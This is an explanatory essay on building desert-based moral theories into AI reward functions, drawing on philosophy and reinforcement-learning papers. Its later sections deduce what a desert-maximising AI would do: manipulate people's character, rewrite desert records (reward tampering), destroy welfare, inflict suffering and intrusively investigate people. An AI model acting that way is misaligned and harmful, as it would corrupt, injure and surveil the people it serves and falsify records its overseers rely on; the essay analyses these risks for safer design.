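Ordinary reward machines also need a labelling function, which turns raw observations into labels such as "good deed". *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes the need for an explicit one, and *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language. For desert, much of the moral judgment is in assigning the labels, such as deciding whether Ines's night at work was a good deed or just part of her job. If a system learns to decide this from reward signals, its answer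 will depend on the judgments of whoever provided the signals.

Learning what to remember may also be harder for desert than for other tasks. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes tasks in which the reward signal supports the steps that update the memory from tasks in which it doesn't. Desert is likely to be the second kind if the reward signal comes only with the bonus, because the agent then gets no signal when Ines saves the building that her deed will matter later.

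### Letting the past fade

A register that adds up everything people have ever received keeps growing. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose to shrink the old total a little at each step before adding the new amount:

Z(now) = γ × Z(before) + u

Here Z is the register, u is the amount the person has just received, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, the agent considers only the present, and if γ is 1, it remembers everything.

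If nobody can receive more than u_max in one step, the register never exceeds u_max/(1 − γ), however long the process lasts. With a maximum of 1 unit per step and γ = 0.9, the limit is 10. Rounding to the nearest tenth gives about 100 possible values for each person, whereas a register without discounting has about 100,000 after 10,000 steps. Recording the average per step doesn't fully solve the problem, because updating an average requires a count of the steps so far, which also grows.

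Kumar and Yeoh tested this in a simulation with ten people and two resources to give out at each step. Two of the people consistently gained more from a resource than the others usually did, so an agent that considered only immediate benefit would keep favouring them. The reward weighted improvements in fairness at 0.9 and total benefit at 0.1. They trained each agent for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and ran every version ten times. They measured final inequality by what people had actually received, without discounting.

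The agent with perfect recall did well in episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, it was no better at maintaining fairness than an agent with no memory of past allocations. Agents that discounted the past could still learn fair policies in episodes that long. In the main experiments, a discount factor of 0.99 worked well for both measures of fairness.

Perfect recall made learning harder for this algorithm, but that doesn't show that fairness over long periods requires forgetting. Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge that perfect recall might succeed with much more training. Another kind of record, which they didn't test, might also work. One of their measures depends only on the worst-off person's total. For that measure, it is enough to record how far each person is above the lowest total, and a fair policy keeps those differences small.

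One moral argument for discounting the past uses a case in which Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. An agent that equalises lifetime totals might give Bob everything until he catches up, which seems unfair to Alice. But a theory of desert can handle this case without discounting the past. If Alice earned what she received during those ten steps and Bob has not yet earned anything, neither has less than they deserve when he arrives.

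Kumar and Yeoh discount what people have received, but not what they have done. Discounting deeds by the same rule would have large effects. The table shows how much a deed originally worth 10 units would still count later.

| Discount factor | Steps until it counts half | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 3.5 | Less than 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 9.9 | 9.0 |

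Suppose the factor is 0.9 and both registers fade. If Ines gets her 10 units immediately, the deed and the payment fade together and the account stays balanced. If nobody pays her for ten steps, delay alone reduces the amount the agent records as due to 3.5 units. If she then receives the full 10, the record shows her as overpaid by 6.5, and the agent will favour Jonas to make up for it.

If only receipts fade, the agent repeats the error of the agent that recorded only deeds, but more slowly. Ten steps after Ines receives 10 units, the register has fallen to 3.5, and she again appears to have received less than she deserves. To keep the register at 10, the agent would have to give her 1 unit at every step forever.

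Discounting might be more plausible for wrongdoing. Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research showing that people become more willing to forgive over time. But a victim can forgive a wrong without thinking the wrongdoer deserves any better. The same rule would also discount good deeds, and few people think a rescue deserves less gratitude just because it happened forty years ago.

The effect also depends on the length of a step, which engineers may choose for convenience. If each step is a year and each year of Ana's nursing is worth 1 unit, her thirty years count as about 9.6 units on the day she stops. If each step is a day, less than a hundredth of the value of her nursing or of Berit's fraud remains in the record 44 days later, so the agent again treats the two women almost alike.

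## What a record of deeds keeps and loses

Suppose an agent's registers are accurate, never fade and feed into the right formula, so the agent ranks every outcome exactly as a desert-adjusted theory does. Many philosophers would still say the agent has lost part of what desert involves, because a ranking leaves out why someone deserves a thing and who owes it to them. A more basic worry is that the same method can turn so many theories into something to maximise that doing this with desert may be no achievement.

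### Whether maximising rules anything out

Moral philosophers call the method *consequentializing*. *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (Portmore 2007) describes it as taking whatever is relevant to whether an act is right in a non-consequentialist theory and treating it as relevant to how good the outcome is. If a theory forbids breaking promises, we can count a broken promise as a bad consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies the method to a theory on which acts are right if God wills them, and God wills that we keep the Ten Commandments. Its consequentialist counterpart forbids the same acts by ranking outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above those in which the agent breaks one.

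Kantians could use the same recipe to reach all of utilitarianism's verdicts, by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. So the fact that a maximising agent can follow a theory of desert is no evidence that desert is really about outcomes. Portmore and James Dreier think that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder (2017) thinks the more important question is whether we should consequentialize a theory, assuming that we can.

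Economists have a similar device. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that people's preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she wouldn't rush to take it herself. She ends up in the same chair either way, so the *culmination outcome* is the same, but the *comprehensive outcome* also includes how she got there. Her preferences over comprehensive outcomes are consistent. A theory of desert extends the outcome further back to include what people did before the choice, so "Ana gets the drug after thirty years of nursing" describes a more comprehensive outcome than "a patient gets the drug".

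John Broome asked when to stop dividing outcomes in this way. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) discusses his example in detail. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences run in a circle, so no ranking of the three options fits them. But Maurice explains that staying home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, though not if the alternative were Rome. If staying home counts as two different outcomes, a ranking does fit, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering. If people may always divide outcomes like this, the rule against circular preferences no longer excludes anything.

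In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome argues against moderate followers of Hume, who think that no single preference is irrational but that some patterns of preference are. He proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Applied to desert, this rule lets an agent's state include Ana's nursing but not the day of the week she was born. But the designers still need a list of the differences that justify a preference, and writing that list is much of the work of constructing a theory of desert.

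Dreier suggested a more permissive test. Maurice may divide the outcomes if he cares about the difference, which he can show by preferring home, when the alternative was Rome, to mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice. Mamou objects that people whose reasons are as good as Maurice's can fail this test. Mauricette makes the same three choices because going to Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her reason concerns Rome, so she may well prefer mountaineering to either version of staying at home.

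Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that consequentializing does have limits. Brown treats "the good" as a name for the one thing we ought to maximise, if there is such a thing, much as chemists once used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning bodies released. A theory's verdicts then fit exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds if and only if they meet three conditions:

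- *Agent neutrality.* Which options are right does not depend on who is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas.* Every choice includes at least one right option.
- *Dominance.* If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in a choice that includes x.

One theory that violates dominance permits any outcome with at least 80 per cent of the welfare in the best available outcome. If the options contain 80, 100 and 120 units of welfare, 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If an option with 60 units replaces the one with 120, the option with 80 becomes right, although 100 is still available. No fixed ranking of worlds produces both results.

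An agent whose state contains its whole history avoids most of these limits. Every outcome it considers includes the choice that led to it, so the same outcome never appears in two choices. Agent neutrality and dominance then exclude nothing, because they only restrict choices that share options. Brown acknowledges a similar point about people. If we consider only choices that someone could really face, my options may never overlap with yours, and in that case agent neutrality has no effect. The only remaining condition is that the agent must always have a permissible option. Any behaviour then maximises value if we assign 1 to each history in which the agent has acted exactly as it does act, and 0 to every other history.

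Saying that an agent maximises some function of its history therefore tells us nothing about what it will do. Over the six weeks in which an agent gives bonuses to Ines and Jonas, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sequences of recipients, and for each one, some function of history ranks it highest. If we know that the agent maximises the quadratic example function, using only registers of deeds and receipts, we can narrow these to the 15 sequences in which Ines gets four bonuses and Jonas gets two. This holds for any positive number in place of 0.05.

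So a theory of desert can still restrict behaviour, but it does so by having few registers and a simple formula. This makes other losses harder to repair, because each new variable gives designers more freedom to make whatever behaviour they like count as best.

### Why someone deserves something

Feldman held that good conduct and past injuries both make people more deserving. Suppose Rosa has pulled a family from a river, and Viktor has lost two fingers to a machine his employer neglected to repair. Each now has 10 units of welfare and deserves 15. The town gives Viktor a medal for bravery and Rosa a payment for industrial injuries, and each award adds 5 units to its recipient's welfare.

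On every formula that uses only w and d, giving the medal to Viktor and the payment to Rosa is just as good as the reverse, because both people still have the level of welfare they deserve. But Viktor hasn't done anything brave, and Rosa isn't injured. Joel Feinberg's list of ordinary desert claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, includes many kinds of desert that a single number can't distinguish. A researcher who perfects a serum that prevents disease may deserve gratitude, the victim of an industrial accident may deserve compensation from a negligent employer, and a criminal may deserve the community's contempt.

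Bad effects don't explain what is wrong with the mix-up in a single case where both recipients are pleased and nobody else finds out. The town has still failed to thank Rosa or to compensate Viktor. A general practice of giving medals to the injured may be bad only because of its effects, since medals would soon mean nothing and people would lose the welfare that medals now provide.

A better reply is to keep a separate account for each ground of desert. Rosa is 5 units short on her reward account, and Viktor is 5 units short on his compensation account. After the mix-up, each is still 5 short on one account and 5 over on the other. If the quadratic penalty applies to each account separately, each person loses 2 × 0.05 × 25 = 2.5 units of value, so the outcome is worth 25 instead of 30. Clara's deserved level might rise because of either kindness or need, and separate accounts also let the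 theory give these two cases different values.

With this repair, an agent that recognizes five grounds of desert needs ten numbers per person instead of two. It also needs rules about which benefits count towards which account and whether a surplus in one account can make up for a shortfall in another. If a surplus always makes up for a shortfall, the accounts merge and the original problem returns. If it never does, the agent may keep sending compensation to someone who is already far better off than he deserves to be overall. A sensible rule would be somewhere in between, but the theories discussed so far don't specify it.

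### Apologies and other things that are not welfare

Separate accounts don't help if what someone deserves has no effect on their welfare, like the apology owed to the man who cares about neither his damaged plants nor his neighbour. Keeping more accounts of welfare gives an agent no reason to prefer that he gets the apology.

Theorists who count only welfare accept this result, but on Feinberg's view it is a serious omission. He held that the basic thing people deserve is always a responsive attitude, such as approval or disapproval, and that they deserve particular treatment because it fittingly expresses that attitude. A student deserves an A because it expresses approval of good work. If Feinberg was right, an agent that records only welfare records the medal's effects but omits the gratitude, which is the basic thing Rosa deserves.

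The agent's designers could add a variable that equals 1 while an apology is due and 0 otherwise, and subtract a fixed amount from the outcome's value while it equals 1. They would have to choose that amount. If they chose 2 units, the agent would arrange the apology rather than provide a benefit worth less than 2 units, but would leave the man without an apology whenever it could do more good elsewhere. The formulas based on welfare avoid this choice because they measure everything in the same unit. If apologies, respect and grades have value of their own, the designers must decide how much each is worth in that unit.

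The agent would have to record how well each person's treatment matches what they deserve, for every kind of treatment that matters. The variable can't simply count good things, because if a student who deserves a C gets a B, the grade is a mistake even if nobody is worse off.

It also matters who provides the treatment. If the agent writes the man a letter of apology and signs the neighbour's name, the neighbour hasn't apologised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests handling this by including the provider in the description of the thing deserved. An elderly professor might deserve "respect from his unruly students" and not just "respect". A state can represent this in principle, but in practice the agent would need to know whether the students respect the professor or are only pretending to, and whether the neighbour is sorry.

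### Whom the agent owes

Saying who should provide something still doesn't imply that they owe it to anyone. Stephen Kershnar, who edited a special issue of the journal *Philosophies* called *Desert: Ground, Object, and Geometry*, describes a disagreement about whether desert is a feature of what is good or of what is right. In a 2022 paper for that issue, Kagan explores the second possibility on behalf of deontologists, who think an act's rightness doesn't depend only on its outcome, though he isn't one himself.

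Kagan finds twelve possible duties by combining three distinctions. A duty can be positive (to bring people closer to what they deserve) or negative (not to move them further from it). It can be owed to particular individuals or concern how good the state of affairs is. And it can be about comparative desert, noncomparative desert, or both together. Deontologists can accept some of these duties and reject others.

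Six of the twelve concern the value of states of affairs, and a maximising agent doesn't fully capture even these. Kagan points out that deontologists may think we have only a weak duty to improve how well people's welfare matches their desert, and a much stronger duty not to make the match worse. A maximising agent doesn't make this distinction, because it treats causing a loss the same as failing to bring about an equal gain.

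Maximizing desert-adjusted value differs most clearly from following duties to individuals when helping one person requires harming another. Suppose Elana deserves 20 units of welfare and has 20, while someone else deserves 20 and has 10. Moving 5 units from Elana to the other person lowers the quadratic example function by 6.25 for her and raises it by 8.75 for the other person, so the agent will do it. Kagan thinks a deontologist would say that this wrongs Elana, even if people on the whole get more of what they deserve. A moderate deontologist could allow it if enough were at stake, but a gain of 2.5 would hardly be enough.

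The designers can add a register of any welfare the agent has taken from people who had no more than they deserved, and attach a heavy penalty to it. This protects Elana in the simple case. But suppose two other agents will each take 5 units from someone unless this agent takes 5 from Elana. If the register includes violations by all agents, one violation is better than two, so the agent takes the welfare from her. According to Kagan, deontologists will think this is wrong too. To prevent it, the register must include only the agent's own violations.

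Two agents with the same formula will then rank the same outcomes differently, because each gives special weight to its own acts. Brown concludes that such a theory has no single good that everyone ought to maximise. Howard disagrees in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing that a consequentialist theory can include constraints like the one protecting Elana and still use a value that is the same for everyone. This dispute matters less to someone designing a single agent, who may only want it to act as the deontological theory requires. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own moral theory for a similarly practical purpose, to use decision theory when information is incomplete.

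Even an agent that counts only its own violations can get the wrong result. Suppose it will take welfare from two people tomorrow unless it takes some from Elana today. A simple count again favours taking from her. The designers could make each violation count a tenth as much as a similar one the day before. The agent would then leave Elana alone, but it would also prefer wronging someone tomorrow to wronging someone today, for no good reason.

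Duties to individuals also raise the question of who can cancel them. If Jonas is owed a bonus and asks the agent to give it to someone in greater need, he seems able to give up his claim. Kagan points out a problem with letting people waive claims. Suppose a woman deserves 100 units of welfare and has 110. A positive duty to give people what they deserve seems to require lowering her welfare by 10, and if we owe that duty to her, we would owe it to her to make her worse off. We could avoid this odd result by saying that she can waive her claim, but then criminals could presumably waive their punishment. The agent's state could record waivers, but someone would first have to decide which claims people can waive.

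Even if the designers added all of these variables, the agent would still give Ines her bonus because doing so increases a total, not because she has a claim to it. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross raised a related objection to consequentialist accounts of promising, arguing that even if broken promises are bad, we think so only because it is wrong to break a promise. *The Right, the Good and the Problem of Distinct Identities* similarly argues that the value of justice in Feldman's theory is entirely derivative, and also that the theory gives justice absolute priority. The second charge doesn't apply to the quadratic example function, in which more welfare can sometimes outweigh a worse match with desert.

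Consequentialists can answer the charge about derivative value by saying that Ines's claim explains why the agent ought to prefer outcomes in which she gets her bonus, and that this preference explains why giving it to her is right. The explanation then starts with her claim, even though the theory is still consequentialist. This is a reasonable defence of a moral theory, because a theory can include reasons as well as a ranking, whereas a value function contains only the ranking.

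The missing reason can affect behaviour in situations the designers didn't foresee. Suppose Jonas waives his claim and the state has no variable for waivers. An agent that understood that it owed him the bonus could recognise that it no longer does, but an agent with only the value function will keep trying to give it to him. The designers can add the variable after they notice the mistake, but adding variables doesn't give the agent an understanding of why they matter.

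### What happened and what the record shows

All these repairs assume that a variable labelled "deeds" represents what people did, but it might instead represent what some file or memory now contains. An agent will rank outcomes the same way on either interpretation as long as the record is accurate. The rankings can differ if the record changes without any change in what people did.

Suppose a fire destroys Ana's employment file, and the agent's entry for what she deserves falls from 20 to a default of 10, while her welfare stays at 10. If the quadratic example function uses the entry, the value of her life rises from 5 to 10, so the fire counts as an improvement to the world. If the function uses what she actually did, the fire destroys some evidence but leaves the value of her life at 5.

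The same difference appears when a record is corrected. If a clerk had entered 5 for Ana by mistake, correcting the entry to 20 would lower the value based on the record from 8.75 to 5. An agent that valued the record would treat the correction as a loss, and would also have a reason to alter records itself. An agent that valued the facts would welcome the correction, because it would help the agent make better decisions about Ana.

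A variable for the facts is unusual in that the agent can't change the part of it that concerns the past. Brown notes that people can choose to stop existing but can't choose never to have existed, because they already exist when they make the choice. Ana's nursing is also fixed, but the variable still matters because it affects how much good giving her the drug would do. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act's outcome can include the fact that it compensates a victim of past injustice, even though the act did not cause the injustice.

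So the designers should use a variable for the facts and treat files, memories and witnesses as evidence about it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switched Ana's file with Berit's, so that Ana deserves 20 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Her expected desert level is then 18.5. With the quadratic example function, the agent can use this average when deciding who should get the drug. The uncertainty also lowers the expected value of her life by about 1.01, but this amount is the same however much welfare she has. With Skow's function, the agent has to work out the value for each possible desert level separately.

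Designers will find it harder to ensure that a real machine uses the variable this way. The machine's register is always a present physical object, and any reward signal also comes from something present, such as a sensor or a file. The designers can reward the machine for matching the facts only by checking one trace against another. Several independent records make this check more reliable, since a fire or a careless clerk is unlikely to affect them all in the same way.

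Some deeds leave no trace. If Ana's patients have died, her files have burned and nobody remembers her work, she still deserves 20, but even the best-designed agent cannot find that out.

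## What an AI that maximised desert-adjusted value would do

A formula that ranks outcomes also ranks every way of reaching them, including ways its author never considered. The behaviours described here are deductions about what an AI system would do if it had one of these formulas as its only goal, could affect a whole society, and reliably found the highest-scoring option. Nobody has observed these behaviours in a machine, and a system with other goals or weaker powers might show none of them.

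### Changing what people deserve

The value of a life depends on both w and d, so an agent can raise it by changing either. Skarsaune describes a case in which Happy Nasty and Unhappy Nice live on a desert island and nobody can change their welfare. But we can give Happy Nasty a copy of *Reasons and Persons*, which unavoidably also gives Unhappy Nice a copy of *The Art of the Deal*. This *deservingness transfer* makes Happy Nasty a little more virtuous and Unhappy Nice a little less.

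On Skow's logarithmic function, the transfer raises the value of Happy Nasty's life from 2.7 to 4.2 and lowers the value of Unhappy Nice's from 4.0 to 3.7. These figures fit a case in which Happy Nasty has 10 units of welfare and her deserved level rises from 1 to 2, while Unhappy Nice has 1 unit and her deserved level falls from 10 to 9. The table applies the same numbers to the other formulas, with exponents of ½ and 2 for Carlson's. The last column shows how much welfare we would have to give Unhappy Nice to do as much good as the transfer.

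| Formula | Happy Nasty | Unhappy Nice | Gain | Equivalent gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 10 → 20 | 10 → 9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Subtraction | 1 → 2 | −8 → −7 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Carlson | 4 → 4.8 | −71 → −55 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| Quadratic example | 6.0 → 6.8 | −3.1 → −2.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Skow | 2.7 → 4.2 | 4.0 → 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Under every formula, the agent would make the transfer rather than nearly double Unhappy Nice's welfare by giving her 0.8 units. Under subtraction, Carlson's formula and the quadratic formula, her life gains value as she becomes morally worse, because she comes closer to deserving her low welfare. An agent using any of these three formulas would corrupt her even if that did nothing for Happy Nasty.

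A maximiser wouldn't stop at one unit. If the two women's desert levels must add up to 11, Skow's function is highest when Happy Nasty deserves 10 and Unhappy Nice deserves 1, for a total of 11. Giving Unhappy Nice the 10 units of welfare and Happy Nasty the 1 would also produce 11, since either way one person has and deserves 10 and the other has and deserves 1. Skarsaune's main complaint is that the theories don't distinguish between giving people what they deserve and making them deserve what they have.

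The same structure could arise outside a desert island. In Skarsaune's other example, a rich class lives well and a poor class has barely enough to live on, and nobody can change that. But changing the programmes on state television would slowly make the rich a little more virtuous and the poor a little less so. An AI that chose what people watched could make such changes every day.

### Replies to the transfer objection

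A desert theorist could add a constraint against deliberately making anyone less deserving. Skarsaune doubts that the theorist could stop at one constraint. If sabotaging someone's character is wrong because it violates her autonomy, many other acts that improve the outcome are wrong for the same reason, and little remains of the rule that we should bring about the best outcome. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to explain why acts are right, but it matters less to an engineer, who can forbid one kind of act without a unified explanation.

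The theorist could instead treat the sabotage as bad in itself and subtract a penalty for it. On Skow's function, a penalty of 1.5 for each unit of desert removed would protect Unhappy Nice. But no fixed penalty is enough in every case, because an extra unit of desert is worth more the further a person's welfare exceeds what she deserves. If Happy Nasty had 100 units of welfare and deserved 1, the first small step of a transfer to her would add value at a rate of about 3.6 per unit of desert, even after subtracting the loss in Unhappy Nice's life.

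Neither reply covers cases in which nobody becomes less deserving, either. Skarsaune imagines parents and teachers dividing their efforts between sunny children, who enjoy life in most circumstances, and gloomier ones. Suppose two pupils each deserve 10 units, but the sunny one will have 20 and the gloomy one 5. A course of moral instruction would raise what either pupil deserves to 11. On Skow's function, the course adds 0.72 to the world's value if the sunny pupil takes it and 0.37 if the gloomy one does. On the quadratic example function, teaching the gloomy pupil makes the world worse by 0.55. An AI tutor that maximised either function would therefore give its moral lessons to the sunny children.

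Arneson anticipated a weaker objection, in which an agent makes someone less deserving without making anyone else more so. He answered that deservingness is itself valuable, and that an extra unit of it is worth more in a sinner than in a saint. That may stop the agent from corrupting a saint when nobody else becomes more deserving. But transferring desert from Unhappy Nice to Happy Nasty leaves the total unchanged, and the extra weight for sinners makes the transfer look even better.

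His other reply is more promising. If nobody can influence how deserving someone else is, transfers are impossible. Skarsaune calls such a desert base *insulated* and points out that it must exclude virtue, good and evil deeds, and ordinary effort, because they all depend partly on upbringing. Arneson's candidate is conscientiousness, a steady disposition to pursue what one believes to be right after an honest attempt to find out what is right. Upbringing affects that too, so only the part that comes from a person's own uncaused free will counts.

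Arneson accepts that a conscientious Nazi, raised to believe sincerely in Nazi morality, would be highly deserving on his account. Someone like Forrest Gump, who is kind and generous without ever thinking about right and wrong, gets no credit. Arneson can say that we praise people like Gump and punish Nazis because this is useful. To set usefulness aside, Skarsaune imagines that both men are permanently stranded on separate islands and that we can send one of them a hammock and a mosquito net. On Arneson's account, other things being equal, the Nazi should get them.

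Insulation creates another problem for an AI, which would have to estimate how much of a person's conscientiousness came from uncaused free will. Everything it could observe about the person would also reflect genes and upbringing. If it can't tell how people differ in the part that came from free will, it must use the same expected desert level for everyone. With the quadratic example function, it will then divide any fixed total equally, so desert no longer affects what anyone gets.

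### Editing the record

If the agent's formula uses the entry in a register instead of the deed itself, the agent can raise its score by rewriting the entry. The patients Ana and Berit each have 10 units of welfare, but Ana deserves 20 and Berit deserves 5, so the quadratic example function values their lives at 5 and 8.75. Changing both entries to 10 raises each value to 10 and the total by 6.25, without changing either woman's welfare or what she deserves.

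An agent that can keep every desert entry equal to the person's current welfare never incurs a penalty, so V equals w. The hospital's drug is then worth 5 units whichever woman gets it. The agent is in effect an ordinary utilitarian, and its desert entries are false. On Skow's function, value always rises with d, so the agent would give everyone the largest number the register could hold. Another unit of welfare would then be worth almost exactly 1 for any recipient, and desert would again make no difference.

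*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this kind of behaviour in general. In one example, an agent gets a reward for diamonds in a goal area, but it can also add fake diamonds to its observations, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

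Everitt and colleagues also give a test for when an agent has a reason to influence something. The agent must be able to change it, and the change must increase the agent's reward. An agent that values the past fact has no reason to influence that fact, because it can't change the past, and the record matters to it only as evidence. They argue that in a structure like this, the only reason to influence the record is to make it more informative.

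Such an agent can still be wrong about the past. If Berit forges a file that credits her with Ana's career, and the agent gives her the drug as a result, the world gains 1.25 instead of the 8.75 it would have gained from treating Ana. Anyone who knows how the agent allocates benefits has a motive to try this.

### Taking welfare away

On the quadratic example function, welfare more than 10 units above the deserved level makes the world worse, so an agent maximising value would remove it. Suppose a lottery winner deserves 20 and has 60. His life then has a value of −20. If the agent destroys 30 units of his welfare, the value rises to 25, even though nobody else receives anything. Giving those units to someone in need would raise the total value more, but if the agent couldn't do that, it would destroy them.

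The agent would push someone's welfare below zero only if the person deserved less than −10. If a man deserves −30 and has 0, making him suffer 20 units raises the desert-adjusted value of his life from −45 to −25. The table shows when other theories favour the same acts if each person is considered alone.

| Theory | When removing welfare is an improvement | When suffering is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
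| Product | When d is negative | When d is negative, without limit |
| Subtraction | Never, but removal down to d costs nothing | Never, but suffering down to a negative d costs nothing |
| Carlson's formula | Never | Never |
| Skow's function (positive w and d only) | Never | Not covered |
| Quadratic example | Above d + 10 | Down to d + 10, when d is below −10 |
| Kagan's mountains, with a straight eastern slope steeper than 1 | Above the peak | Down to the peak, if it is negative |

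The product formula is the most dangerous theory to maximise. If a man deserves −10, each unit of pain he suffers adds 10 to the value of the world, so the agent would never have a reason to stop hurting him. Kagan's mountains set a limit, because value peaks when a person has the welfare he deserves and falls on either side of that level. An agent that followed the moderate view, on which nobody deserves to suffer, would never push anyone's welfare below zero, though it might still reduce a rich man's welfare to the level he deserves.

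Campbell's *Axiological Retributivism and the Desert Neutrality Paradox* (2022) discusses the view that an outcome can be good in itself because someone suffers as he deserves. Larry Temkin's test for sympathy with this view is to imagine Hitler enjoying a glorious afterlife and then catching a cold. Temkin's reaction is "Hooray for the cold!" A maximiser that agreed with Temkin would deliberately give Hitler a cold.

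A retributivist could instead adopt the sea-level skyline, on which deserved suffering is neutral rather than good. An agent using it would inflict just as much suffering on people who already exist. But the agent would no longer gain by creating wicked people and punishing them, as it would on the standard skyline if the peaks were high enough.

Campbell argues that retributivists will face pressure to accept a range of negative welfare levels at which adding a deserving person makes the world neither better nor worse in terms of desert. Suppose adding a man who deserves a welfare of −10 is exactly neutral whether he gets −10 or −12. The two outcomes should then be equally good, even though only the first gives him what he deserves. Campbell thinks that rejecting retributivism is one reasonable response, and that the view that deserved suffering is merely neutral may avoid the paradox.

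Some people might think that Hitler gets what he deserves only if human agents inflict the suffering as just punishment. On that view, an AI couldn't improve the world by punishing him itself, but it could still do so by persuading people to punish him.

Uncertainty about what people deserve makes these results worse. On the quadratic example function, someone's best welfare level depends only on the average of the desert levels they might have. Suppose a suspect with 10 units of welfare is equally likely to be innocent and deserve 20 or guilty and deserve −40. The average is −10, so his best level is 0, and the agent takes all 10 units. This lowers the value of his life by 25 if he is innocent and raises it by 35 if he is guilty, for an average gain of 5. The function contains no presumption of innocence, though a curve on which excessive punishment is worse than leniency would provide some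 protection.

### Investigating people's pasts

An agent that allocates by desert also has a reason to find out what people deserve. Suppose someone's desert level, d, is equally likely to be 0 or 20, and the agent has unlimited welfare to give. On the quadratic example function, the best welfare level for a known d is d + 10.

- *Without knowing d*, the agent uses the average of 10 and gives 20 units. The life is worth 20 − 0.05 × 20² = 0 if d is 0, and 20 if d is 20. The expected value is 10.
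- *Knowing d*, the agent gives 10 units if d is 0, for a value of 10 − 0.05 × 10² = 5, and 30 units if d is 20, for a value of 30 − 0.05 × 10² = 25. The expected value is 15.

The information is therefore worth 5 units per person. In general it is worth 0.05 times the variance of d, so the agent gains most by investigating the people it is least sure about. If many people with independent odds of this kind must share a fixed total, learning everyone's desert level is still worth nearly 5 units per person.

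Partial evidence is worth less than certainty. Testimony from a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time about whether d is 0 or 20 is worth 1.8 units, and from one who is right 90 per cent of the time, 3.2. Going from 90 per cent to certainty adds another 1.8, as much as going from a coin toss to 80 per cent. An agent that has already learned a good deal about someone may therefore gain even more by investigating further.

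These gains could justify intrusive methods. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with a reason to learn what its user wants might forcefully interrogate the user. An agent that needed to know what millions of people deserved would have a similar reason to question them, read their messages and interview their former friends.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two older arguments against distributing by desert, both rooted in Hume. The epistemological argument is that we can't know enough about people's lives, such as how much of someone's success came from effort rather than talent or luck. The pragmatic argument is that even if we could find out, doing so would take too much time and too many resources, and would intrude too much on people's privacy. A capable AI with access to everyone's data would weaken the epistemological argument but make the loss of privacy worse.

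An agent's incentive to investigate what people deserve also depends on the formula. If the agent uses subtraction and has unlimited welfare to give, it gains nothing from learning d, because it can give everyone more than they could deserve. It needs to know d only when welfare is scarce.

### Design choices and their costs

Designers can remove the incentive for deservingness transfers without finding an insulated desert base. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an agent's environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. They give political beliefs as an example, and how deserving people are seems to fit the definition too. They propose that the agent count only the effects of its actions on reward that don't pass through the delicate part.

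The agent evaluates each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default. The designers can hold it at its current value, estimate how it would normally change, or simulate what would happen if the agent followed a trusted policy. If they hold desert at its current value, the agent evaluates the island with Happy Nasty's desert level at 1 and Unhappy Nice's at 10. On Skow's function, sending the books then adds no value, while giving Unhappy Nice one more unit of welfare adds 0.87.

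Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path has a reward of 10 but is blocked by a person, and the long path has a reward of 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long one. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. Similarly, an agent that allocated by desert could still reward Ines for saving her workplace.

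This design removes any desert-based reason to make people better. An AI running a prison, for example, would have no such reason to help prisoners reform. The AI may also change people by accident. In a simulation of content recommendation, Farquhar and colleagues found that the method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, if a comfortable life makes people selfish, an AI that gives them one will make them selfish without counting this for or against its choices. Experiments alone also generally can't identify these path-specific effects over more than one step, so designers need a simulator or additional assumptions.

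For records, designers can base the reward on what the agent believes happened instead of on the entry itself. Everitt and colleagues show that this can remove the incentive to tamper with the reward's inputs if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and the agent judges its plans by its current model of the world. But an agent that forms its beliefs by learning to predict future observations has little reason to track a deed that will never affect any of them, so Ana's nursing could disappear from its beliefs once the last trace was gone.

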